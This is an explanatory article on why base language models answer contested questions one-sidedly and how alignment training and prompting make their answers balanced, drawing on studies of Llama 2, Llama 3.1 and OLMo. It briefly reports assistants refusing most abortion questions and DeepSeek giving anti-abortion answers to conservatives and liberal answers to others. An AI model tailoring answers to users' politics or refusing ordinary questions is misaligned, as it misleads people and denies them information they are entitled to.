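# Why base language models answer contested questions one-sidedly, and how alignment training makes the answers balanced

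## Base models, alignment training and what counts as a balanced answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first pre-train it on a vast body of text, which yields a base model that can continue almost any passage. Alignment training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests. Contested questions are ones on which informed and reasonable people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unresolved. A base model usually continues such a question with one confident view, while the aligned model made from it usually sets out several.

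Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, observed this in Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They asked the base and chat versions 434 short questions on controversial topics, collected five answers to each question from each version, and used another model, GPT-4, to sort the answers by the position they took. Most of the base model's answers argued for either "yes" or "no", while most of the chat version's answers presented both positions.

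### How a base model writes

Models work with tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, gives 50,000 to 200,000 tokens as the size of a typical vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, the text is "The study found that", and the next token might be "participants" with a probability of 8 percent, "women" with 6 percent or "men" with 5 percent, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a stop token or the text reaches its length limit. Each choice therefore affects the ones after it. If an answer begins with "Yes", the model computes the probabilities for every later token from a text that includes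 that "Yes".

Picking the next token is called sampling. Always taking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text, and the same text every time. Most systems instead pick at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens even more, and values above 1 reduce the differences between tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce many different answers, so a claim about how a model answers a question is a claim about a distribution of answers.

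During pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the true next token more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if it were extending a list. It also shows a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named the president correctly, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

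### What alignment training adds

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but it now trains on requests paired with good answers, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach others followed, used roughly 13,000 of these examples, written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them machine-written.

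SFT shows the model good answers but doesn't teach it which of two passable answers is better. To teach that, developers sample several answers to the same request and ask people, or another AI model, to rank them, which is much less work than writing a good answer. A separate network, the reward model, trains on thousands of these rankings until it can give higher scores to the answers raters are likely to prefer.

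In the next step, preference optimisation, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The classic algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A later method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods keep the model close to its starting point, the reference model, because the preference signal only approximates what people want, and optimising too hard for it makes the model worse.

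Lambert writes that SFT corrects the model token by token, whereas preference optimisation evaluates whole answers. This difference matters because balance is a property of a whole answer rather than of any single token.

Training recipes in 2026 have more stages than this. Lambert describes heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, and final stages that merge several specialist models into one. But contested questions have no answer key for a program to check, so SFT and preference optimisation affect how models answer them most directly.

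### One question and several kinds of answer

Take the question "Should voting be compulsory?" and three answers to it, all invented:

- *Yes:* "Yes. Voting is a duty, like jury service, and when everyone votes, politicians have to care about everyone."
- *No:* "No. The right to vote includes the right to stay at home, and the state has no business fining people for using it."
- *Both:* "Supporters see voting as a shared duty and say that full turnout makes parties listen to poorer citizens. Opponents say that a free citizen may abstain, and that forced votes are often careless ones. Much depends on whether you think of voting as a duty or as a liberty."

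The first two answers are one-sided because each argues for a single position. The third is balanced because it fairly presents more than one defensible position. Lake and colleagues used the same three labels for an answer's stance, plus "other" for replies that were off-topic or did not answer.

Several other kinds of answer can be mistaken for balanced ones (the sample lines here are also invented). One is the nuanced answer, which states conditions and the strength of the evidence: "Fines raise turnout where the state enforces them, but it is much less clear that they change policy, so I would support compulsion only where turnout is very low." This answer is careful, but it still argues for a single position. Nuance is about how precisely an answer makes its claims and balance is about how many positions it treats fairly, so an answer can have either without the other.

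A hedged answer, such as "This is a complicated issue, and a lot depends on the circumstances," is vague and gives the reader no arguments. Some measures would have trouble distinguishing it from a balanced answer. For example, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) grades answers partly on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing sample text, with the midpoint labeled "balanced". A hedged answer could be rated at the midpoint because an answer with no content has no slant.

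A model refuses when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I'm not able to discuss political topics." *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusal from avoidance, in which the model stays near the topic but doesn't answer the question. In the paper's example, a model is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies that schools serve pupils aged 5 to 18. Aggregate figures can easily make refusals look like even treatment. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that GPT refused 7 percent of the time on abortion, while five other systems refused between 76 and 100 percent of the time. Scoring each refusal as a moderate answer made every system except GPT look balanced. But the few times DeepSeek did answer, it gave strongly anti-abortion answers to strong conservatives and liberal answers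 to everyone else.

A lean is hardest to spot when the tone is neutral, as in "Supporters point to decades of turnout data, while critics feel that the rule is unfair." The sentence includes both sides and uses no opinion words, but it gives one side data and the other only feelings. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) has a label for something similar in answers to questions that come with two contradictory documents. Its grading separates answers that point out the conflict and leave it open from those that point it out but still lean towards one document.

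"Neutral" is hard to define. Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible, partly because the moderate view between left and right is itself a political position, and partly because silence tends to favour the stronger side. The neutral point also varies. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the language of the prompt accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in where that point lay, and the choice of model for only 12 percent. However, every model received the same translations, so their wording may explain some of the language effect. It is therefore clearer to use "neutral" only for an answer's tone and "balanced" for its content.

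### Contested and settled questions

Whether an answer should be balanced depends on the question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones in *Position*, a proposed roadmap for building many viewpoints into AI systems. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On this view, a contested question has several reasonable answers but, unlike a settled question, no correct one.

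In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction, treating whether to favour carbon taxes as a question of values but not whether climate change is occurring. Questions often involve both values and evidence. Whether voting should be compulsory depends largely on values, but whether fines raise turnout is a matter of evidence, so a balanced answer about compulsory voting need not present the effect of fines as a matter of taste.

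False balance means giving two sides equal standing when the evidence clearly favors one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes it to well-meaning journalists who treat easily checked facts, such as where Barack Obama was born, as if they were matters of opinion. Research on models runs the same risk. One of the "controversial" questions that Lake and colleagues used was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and giving both sides equal standing is not the best way to answer it.

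Philosophers of education have argued for years about which questions count as controversial, since teachers have to decide which ones to teach as open. In *Reading Task*, a guide to a 2007 paper by the philosopher Michael Hand, Aldridge (2026) sets out three tests. The behavioural test counts a question as controversial if people in fact disagree about it. Hand rejects it because it would make the shape of the earth controversial, since some people deny that the earth is round. The political test counts a moral question as controversial if the public values of the state neither commend nor condemn an answer to it. Hand rejects this test too, and Aldridge illustrates why with healthy eating, a private matter that schools may still reasonably encourage. Hand chooses the epistemic test, which counts a question as controversial only if there are rationally defensible views on both sides.

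People could agree on the test and still disagree about its results. Hand applies his test to the morality of homosexual acts, finds no defensible argument that they are wrong, and concludes that teachers should treat the matter as settled. Someone who disagrees can challenge the test or how he applies it. In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) broadly agrees with Hand but finds both of Hand's main arguments for the epistemic test defective. He defends the test only for "momentous" propositions, those where the stakes of believing wrongly are high.

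The definition from Sorensen and colleagues has the same problem, because it joins two of these tests with an "or". A false belief held by a third of a country would pass the test of numbers but fail the test of evidence. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions from above, but somebody has to choose them. Ordinary readers also disagree about which views a balanced answer should include. When Stray and colleagues showed Americans AI answers on 20 divisive issues, balanced answers did well overall, but on abortion, conservatives' approval of them was 26 percent lower than for answers that took the conservative side. Stray and colleagues attribute the drop to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant, shown a balanced answer on school vouchers, wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin".

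### Three forms of pluralism

A model can make room for disagreement in more than one way. Sorensen and colleagues define three.

A model has Overton pluralism if its response contains the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully reflect a particular perspective on request. If asked to answer as a civil libertarian, for example, it should produce a good version of the invented "no", and the one-sidedness is not a fault. A model has distributional pluralism relative to some population if, across many responses, it gives each answer as often as that population does.

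Suppose that 60 percent of adults in a country favour compulsory voting and 40 percent oppose it. A researcher asks a model about it 100 times and gets 60 answers like the invented "yes" and 40 like the invented "no". The shares match, so the model is distributionally pluralist with respect to that country. But none of the 100 answers is Overton-pluralist, and a user who asks once sees only one view. Now suppose that all 100 answers resemble the invented "both". Every user sees both main positions, but the answers no longer match the population, since hardly anyone in it would have answered that way. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the two aims may conflict within one model.

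Even "both" may fall short of Overton pluralism in the strict sense. Some people would require voters to attend a polling station but let them cast a blank ballot, and others would pay voters rather than fine abstainers. If those views are reasonable, an answer that leaves them out is balanced but does not cover the full range of reasonable views, and a one-word answer cannot cover that range.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a claim of pluralism means little unless it specifies whose views count. In their hypothetical example, which could easily apply to voting, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of equal size answer yes to a question. A model that swaps the two groups' response rates still matches the even split in the whole population, but it misjudges each group by 60 percentage points. Of the 29 papers in their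 survey that named both a form of pluralism and a human reference group, only four dealt with Overton pluralism. All four used a whole population as the reference, and none checked coverage against the views of a particular country or subgroup.

Lake and colleagues interpret their Llama 2 results as showing that the chat version has less distributional pluralism than the base model, because its answers to a given question are more alike. They also conclude that a single chat answer includes more of the views that the base model spread across several samples.

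## Why a base model's completion takes one side

A base model continues a text the way similar texts in its training data continue. The words "Compulsory voting is" probably come from a column, a campaign page or a forum post, where one person usually argues one side. The model gives some probability to continuations that support compulsory voting and some to continuations that oppose it, but a single completion tends to take only one side. The disagreement in the training data therefore shows up mostly across completions rather than within one.

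### One sampled author at a time

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, set out this explanation early and illustrated it with a toy encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. One type believes one set of statements, a second believes another set, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, each written by a single author, with no labels for who wrote which. Of the articles that the model then generated, 31 percent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 percent with the second, and 36 percent only with the third. Two generated articles could contradict each other, yet each read like the work of one author. A simple classifier could also identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state five tokens into an article.

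Buyers also disagree about products, but each review usually gives one verdict. Andreas describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to indicate whether a review was positive or negative, with 92 percent accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the model generated positive or negative reviews to match.

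Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea as a formula. For a limited number of author types it comes to this:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(author | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, author)

The sum runs over every kind of author who might have written the prompt, where a "kind of author" includes beliefs, goals and mood. The formula describes picking an author with probability proportional to how well that author fits the prompt, then writing as that author. Pre-training pushes the model's probabilities towards those of its training text, so an ideal base model would reproduce the same mixture.

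The model doesn't literally pick an author first. As Andreas points out, it starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and information about the author enters the text bit by bit as the software samples tokens. Bayes' rule describes how this works. An author's probability after some text is proportional to that author's probability at the start, multiplied by the chance that this author would have written that text. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a completion about compulsory voting that opens with "Voting is a duty":

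| Kind of author | Share at the start | Chance of writing this opening | Share after this opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 50% | 20% | 92.6% |
| Opponent | 40% | 1% | 3.7% |
| Writer who sets out both sides | 10% | 4% | 3.7% |

After four words, the model is almost entirely predicting what a supporter would write next. A different opening, such as "The state has no business", would have favoured the opponent just as strongly. The answer is balanced only if the model samples a continuation typical of the third kind of writer, who is unlikely at the start and becomes less likely with every sentence that a partisan would be more likely to write than this writer would.

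*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that some tokens are "forking tokens", meaning that replacing one with another probable token can change the outcome of all the text that follows. On this view, most tokens affect only the wording. The first word of an answer to a yes-or-no question is an obvious candidate for a forking token.

Real models follow the recipe less neatly than the toy model does. When Lake and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 2 whether the entropy of the universe always increases, the model began one answer with "No" and then wrote that the entropy of the universe as a whole does increase. Still, some evidence suggests that base models approximate the mixture. Kang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of the same models on human dialogue, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The base models predicted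 human-written turns about as well as their own output. The aligned models predicted their own output very well and human turns much worse, as one would expect if alignment training had narrowed many voices to one.

### Llama 3.1 on abortion and Medicare

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the same 84 prompts to the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from Meta. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and continued with the share of counties without an abortion provider. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", followed by the same sentence again and then an attack on the Democrats. The first completion resembles an advocacy group's page and the second a conservative opinion piece, and few people would write both.

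The other examples also vary in direction. The base model said Donald Trump's presidency was "a disaster for the environment" and diversity programmes in the federal government were "not only a good idea, they are the law". It imitated an author most clearly in its completions of two prompts about organisations. For "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it listed free enterprise, limited government and traditional values, as this conservative think tank might on its own website. For "The ACLU fights for", it switched to the first person and wrote "We work to ensure that people in prison are treated with dignity". The prompt contained no "we", but the American Civil Liberties Union's own pages are a likely place to find that sentence.

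The aligned version called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and offered arguments on both sides. It described the Heritage Foundation from the outside, as a conservative think tank, before listing its positions. The two versions gave similar advice on the best way to cook a steak, which Tam included as a control.

These prompts are sentence stems, which encourage one-sided answers more than questions do. "Abortion access in America should be" is the start of an opinion, so the natural way to finish it is with a verdict. A question could come from an encyclopedia, a voter guide or an exam paper as easily as from an opinion column. We therefore can't tell from Tam's examples how much of the one-sidedness comes from the wording of the prompt. Because they are individual completions, we also can't tell how often the same stem would produce the opposite view.

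Tam points out that many studies that find a left-leaning bias in aligned models use political quizzes. These quizzes require the model to agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer.

### Llama 2 on 434 questions

The Llama 2 experiment by Lake and colleagues fills both gaps, since it used questions and sampled each one repeatedly. The questions came from the ConflictingQA dataset. Each was given to the base model under the heading "Query", followed by the heading "Answer", with no example answers. The model gave mostly one-sided answers even though this format resembles a reference page more than an opinionated post.

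Lake and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much the stance varied among the five answers to a question. Entropy is zero when all five answers have the same label and rises as the labels spread out. Three "yes" answers and two "no" answers give 0.97 bits, and the maximum with four stance labels is about 1.92. The chat version's answers were much more consistent than the base model's. This fits the mixture account, in which the base model's uncertainty about the author leads to disagreement between samples. The experiment probably understates that disagreement because it used a low temperature, 0.5.

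The chat version consistently presented both sides. Its low entropy reflects only the consistency, since five identical "yes" answers would also score zero.

Some of the other differences were large. The quality ratings below come from GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 37 | 412 |
| Self-similarity | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.78 |
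| Depth | 1.49 | 4.48 |
| Factuality | 2.30 | 4.26 |

Self-similarity is the number of word stems that appear in both of two answers to the same question, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs of answers. Answer length can't fully explain high self-similarity. Long answers on one topic might overlap more because they contain more words, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an aligned model from OpenAI, averaged only 98 words per answer and had a self-similarity of 0.45, higher than Llama 2 chat's.

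The base model's answers may also be one-sided because they are short. A 37-word answer has little room for a debate. Asked whether Pluto is a planet, the base model replied "Pluto is NOT a planet" and stopped, while the chat version began with the history of the dispute among astronomers. A very short answer can cover two sides, as the invented "both" answer about compulsory voting does in 49 words. But people who answer a question in one sentence usually give only one side, so brevity and one-sidedness tend to occur together in the training data. Comparing the base and chat versions can't separate their effects.

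Lake and colleagues tested whether useful content is lost when one long chat answer replaces five short, varied base answers to the same question. They measured how much of each base answer was missing from the chat answer, first by counting shared words and then by asking GPT-4 to rate the overlap in content. GPT-4 separately rated how helpful each base answer was. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the chat answer usually covered the helpful ones.

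One example from Lake and colleagues is a question about what medicine to take for a cold. They show five answers from a base model. One recommends common painkillers, another recommends a hot bath, fluids and rest, and a third warns against needless antibiotics. The fourth explains how drugs are classified, and the fifth is a fragment of computer code listing doses. The chat model's single answer includes painkillers, fluids, rest and the warning about antibiotics, but leaves out the code.

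The evidence on missing content is weaker for contested questions than this example suggests. Lake and colleagues present the result for a second dataset, 50 open-ended questions from sources such as community forums, where many questions are requests for advice. Advice is easy to combine, because a person with a cold can take a painkiller and also rest. Arguments for and against a policy are harder to combine, and a summary of both may lose the force that each had when someone argued it in full. The helpfulness rating could hide this loss, because it measures how well an answer addresses the user's query, and a judge might mark down a strong one-sided case for being one-sided.

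Lake and colleagues found no sign that alignment training systematically suppressed particular viewpoints in their data, but their method can't detect missing views that the base model also lacks. They tested only small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, on two English datasets. GPT-4 judged the answers' stance, coverage and quality. Because GPT-4 is also an aligned model, it may favour answers that resemble its own. This matters more for the helpfulness scores than for the stance labels, since telling a "yes" from a "both" is less subjective.

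### What decides which side comes up

If a completion follows a sampled author, the mix of authors in the training data should influence which side completions take most often. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined that mix for three open model families whose pre-training data don't overlap. They drew random samples from most of the datasets and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

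| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pre-training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
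| DPO mix | Preference optimisation of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

On average, 5.4 percent of the pre-training documents were politically engaged, compared with about 2.5 percent of the alignment-training documents. The politically engaged documents in the alignment data leaned further left than those in the pre-training data. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

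Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They counted the documents supporting and opposing each policy, and asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 wordings, 30 times per wording. The stances in the data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base version and rose only to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. For Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave so many invalid answers.

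These correlations are less decisive than they seem. Each rests on just eight points, one per policy issue, and the confidence interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The stances in the pre-training datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches its own dataset would match the others nearly as well. Ceron and colleagues say that they found only an association and that changing the data might not change the model in proportion.

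The base models' answers were also weak and inconsistent. OLMo 3 and Falcon showed no significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia showed none on four. On this scale, a score near zero means a model sometimes agrees and sometimes disagrees, as a mixture of partisan authors would.

A base model can look moderate on average without giving moderate answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three base models on an ideological scale using questions from a large American election survey. Nearly all the base results fell close to the political centre, while the aligned versions of the same models landed near strong Democrats. This seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that base models already lean left. But if a base model's answers are noisy, a weak lean could be hidden in an average near the middle, and the average would not show whether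 any single answer was balanced.

The mechanism depends on most opinionated text arguing for one side, but none of this evidence measures whether it does. The "neutral" class used by Ceron and colleagues includes recipes and football reports as well as political articles that treat both sides fairly. They found that the class is largely non-political, but it makes up about 95 percent of the pre-training documents. If only one in twenty of those neutral documents were a balanced political text, such texts would be nearly as common as partisan ones.

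### When one voice presents both sides

Writers of encyclopedia articles, voter guides and school debating handbooks set out several positions. A base model that samples such a writer will produce a balanced answer by the same mechanism that produces a partisan one. On this account, each completion should have one voice, but it should take one side only where most of the likely authors take sides.

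Base models do sometimes give neutral answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) open *Value Drifts* with an example of a base model that is neutral on whether to stop immigration until training moves it to a supportive stance, the reverse of the usual pattern. They prompted base models with a question followed by the word "Response:", sampled five answers, and had GPT-4o classify each as supporting, neutral or opposing. Unlike Lake and colleagues, they had no separate label for off-topic answers, so some of the neutral answers may not have addressed the question. Neutrality on this measure is therefore weaker evidence of balance than a "both" label.

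The share of balanced text in training data may also be growing, because base models increasingly train on text that chatbots wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of web pages available to crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They point out that earlier models shape the style and norms of later models that train on this text. The effect on contested questions could be modest, though, because about four-fifths of the growth came from the least connected sites. These mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and a small business seldom has a page on a topic like abortion. Developers also filter web pages before training on them, so the share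 of AI text in a training set may differ from the share on the web.

Llama 2 came out in 2023, before most of this growth. The label "base" is less informative for later models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a relatively clean example of a model before alignment, because nobody can rule out chatbot output in the training data of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral.

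Developers also add assistant-like text on purpose. Many now include a stage called mid-training, between the main pre-training run and alignment training, in which the model continues to predict tokens but on more carefully chosen data. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes adding instruction-following examples at such early stages as increasingly common. Its own mix was 89 percent web text, 10 percent questions with answers, and 1 percent instruction-following examples. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), making about 1 percent of the training samples instruction data greatly reduces the supervised fine-tuning that a model needs later. Some developers use a much larger share. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 60 billion tokens, with roughly 30 percent of the training budget going to general chat. A model trained this way sees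 billions of tokens of assistant-style conversation before supervised fine-tuning begins.

Base models differ in how often they answer a question rather than merely continue it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several of them 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text and checked which they did. The Qwen2.5 base models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question came inside a template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math had included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in its pre-training data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why it answers without a template. The experiment shows that some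 base models already respond like assistants, but it doesn't show that they give balanced responses, because mathematics questions have correct answers.

A base model may contain some of what makes an assistant even without deliberate additions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea of sampled authors to aligned models. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and alignment training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports part of this with an experiment on Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. In the aligned versions, a direction of internal activity is associated with the assistant character. Adding that direction to the base versions as they completed sentences describing themselves shifted the completions towards helpful kinds of people, which suggests that the later assistant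 inherits much from human characters already in the base model.

But other traits of the assistant hardly exist before alignment training. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested for a preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones and found it small or close to zero in base models. Balance could be either kind of trait, but the direct evidence suggests it is still uncommon in base models, at least on political topics. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), neutral answers made up at most 5.1 percent of the output of base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

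## Getting balanced answers from a base model by prompting alone

If a base model continues a text as its likely author would, a prompt that resembles a transcript of a helpful assistant should produce assistant-like answers without alignment training. Alignment training might then only make the model default to the balanced answers it could already write.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated this idea in general form in *LIMA* as the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pre-training, and alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution here is one part of the range of text the base model can already write, such as reference pages or opinion columns.

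If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, with no preference optimisation. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. They kept the style of the answers uniform and discarded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, which probably also removed many personal opinions. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants, and rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. The workers judged which answer they preferred overall, so the results can't show how the model handled contested questions.

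### Where base and aligned models choose different tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) by comparing base and aligned models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, always picking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base version the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat version's next token. That token was the base version's top choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time.

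The tokens that the base version ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". The two versions differed most near the start of an answer. They usually agreed on factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant.

This evidence is weaker for balance than for facts, because at every position the base model was given the answer that the chat model had written up to that point. After "There are arguments on both sides. Supporters say", a base model will readily continue with a supporter's argument. The comparison therefore shows that the base model can continue a balanced answer, but not that it would start one.

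The base and aligned models can also agree on most tokens and still give different answers, because a few tokens can change the whole answer. Even a stylistic word such as "however" may introduce the other side in an answer about abortion. Suppose a balanced answer of 200 tokens contains five unlikely tokens, each with a 1 percent probability under the base model. The models would agree on the other 97.5 percent of the tokens, but the base model would have a one in ten billion chance of picking all five (0.01⁵). Its chance of giving some balanced answer is much higher, because many other wordings would also be balanced.

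### A prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues then tried to replace training with a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. It begins with general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three sample requests with answers. The user's question comes last, and the base model continues the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the pattern from the prompt while its parameters stay the same.

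The three sample requests are for types of renewable energy, ways a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the third is a refusal that includes alternatives. Each answer has a friendly opening and a closing remark, with several points listed in between where the request allows.

OpenAI models rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for Llama 2 7B rose from 2.90 with a plain template to 4.33 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their developers' aligned versions did, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. A different set of three examples worked equally well. Lin and colleagues still expected that tasks such as coding, mathematics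 and interactive agents might need training.

URIAL's examples include no contested questions, and its instructions don't ask for more than one point of view. The closest it comes is a line that allows the assistant to decline "some controversial topics". Even so, Lake and colleagues report that the URIAL prompt, like fine-tuning, moved Llama 2's answers to contested questions towards presenting several views in one response. The prompt also made the stances of the five answers to each question more consistent.

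The prompted answers to the ConflictingQA questions were also much longer than the unprompted ones, averaging 203 words. Their self-similarity was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for the unprompted base model and 0.36 for the chat version, so prompting preserved more of the base model's variety than training did.

On the mixture account, the stances are more balanced because the examples make a careful, polite assistant the likely author, and such writers tend to set out both sides of a dispute. But the format of the examples might be enough by itself. A model prompted with long answers that make several points will probably write another, and on a contested question those points can easily include arguments from both sides. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

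### Imitating the aligned model's answers

Lake and colleagues then asked how closely a prompted base model could imitate its aligned version. They argue that if a prompt can consistently bring out an ability, it is reasonable to say the model already has it.

They tried prompts with increasing amounts of information about how the chat model answers. For each question, they took one answer from the chat model and five from the prompted base model. They measured the overlap in word stems between the chat model's answer and each of the five, as for self-similarity, and kept the highest score. The table shows the average of these highest scores for Llama 2 on ConflictingQA.

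| What the prompt contained before the question | Best match with the chat answer |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.11 |
| URIAL's three requests with human-written answers | 0.24 |
| The same three requests with the chat model's answers | 0.26 |
| Three random ConflictingQA questions with the chat model's answers | 0.27 |
| The three most similar ConflictingQA questions with the chat model's answers | 0.27 |
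| Three questions whose chat answers most resembled the target answer, with those answers | 0.27 |
| URIAL's three requests with the chat model's answers and summaries of them, plus a summary of the target answer | 0.31 |

For comparison, the chat model's answers matched one another at 0.36. The base model came closer to the chat model's level on LIMA-OE, the second dataset, which includes many requests for advice. There the prompt with summaries reached 0.33, while the chat model's answers matched one another at 0.34. On ConflictingQA, a Mistral base model given the same kind of prompt matched its aligned version at 0.35, as closely as that version's answers matched one another.

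These closest matches depended on hints. Before answering each question, the base model received GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. If the summary lists the main arguments on each side, the base model only has to expand it. The result shows that a base model can produce text like the chat model's, but not that it would come up with the same content without the summary.

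The prompts with random or similar questions are a fairer test, because they show how the chat model answers contested questions without giving away its answer to the current one. With these prompts, the base model's answers matched Llama 2 Chat's at 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the aligned version of Mistral and 0.21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were much shorter. So without hints, a prompted base model used about as many of the chat model's words as another company's aligned model did. This is good evidence that the base model can supply much of the content of such answers as well as their style.

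The comparison with 0.36 favors the base model, however, because it uses the best of the model's five attempts but an average pair of chat answers. A user who asks once gets a typical attempt, and the average over all five was only 0.25, even with the summary in the prompt.

Word overlap can also fail to reflect a difference in balance. On the question about Pluto, the base model with the URIAL prompt first said that Pluto "is no longer considered a planet" and only later mentioned that many people disagree. The chat model opened with the dispute. Both answers then explained the official definition, and Lake and colleagues measured their similarity at 0.34, far above the 0.02 for the base model's reply without that prompt.

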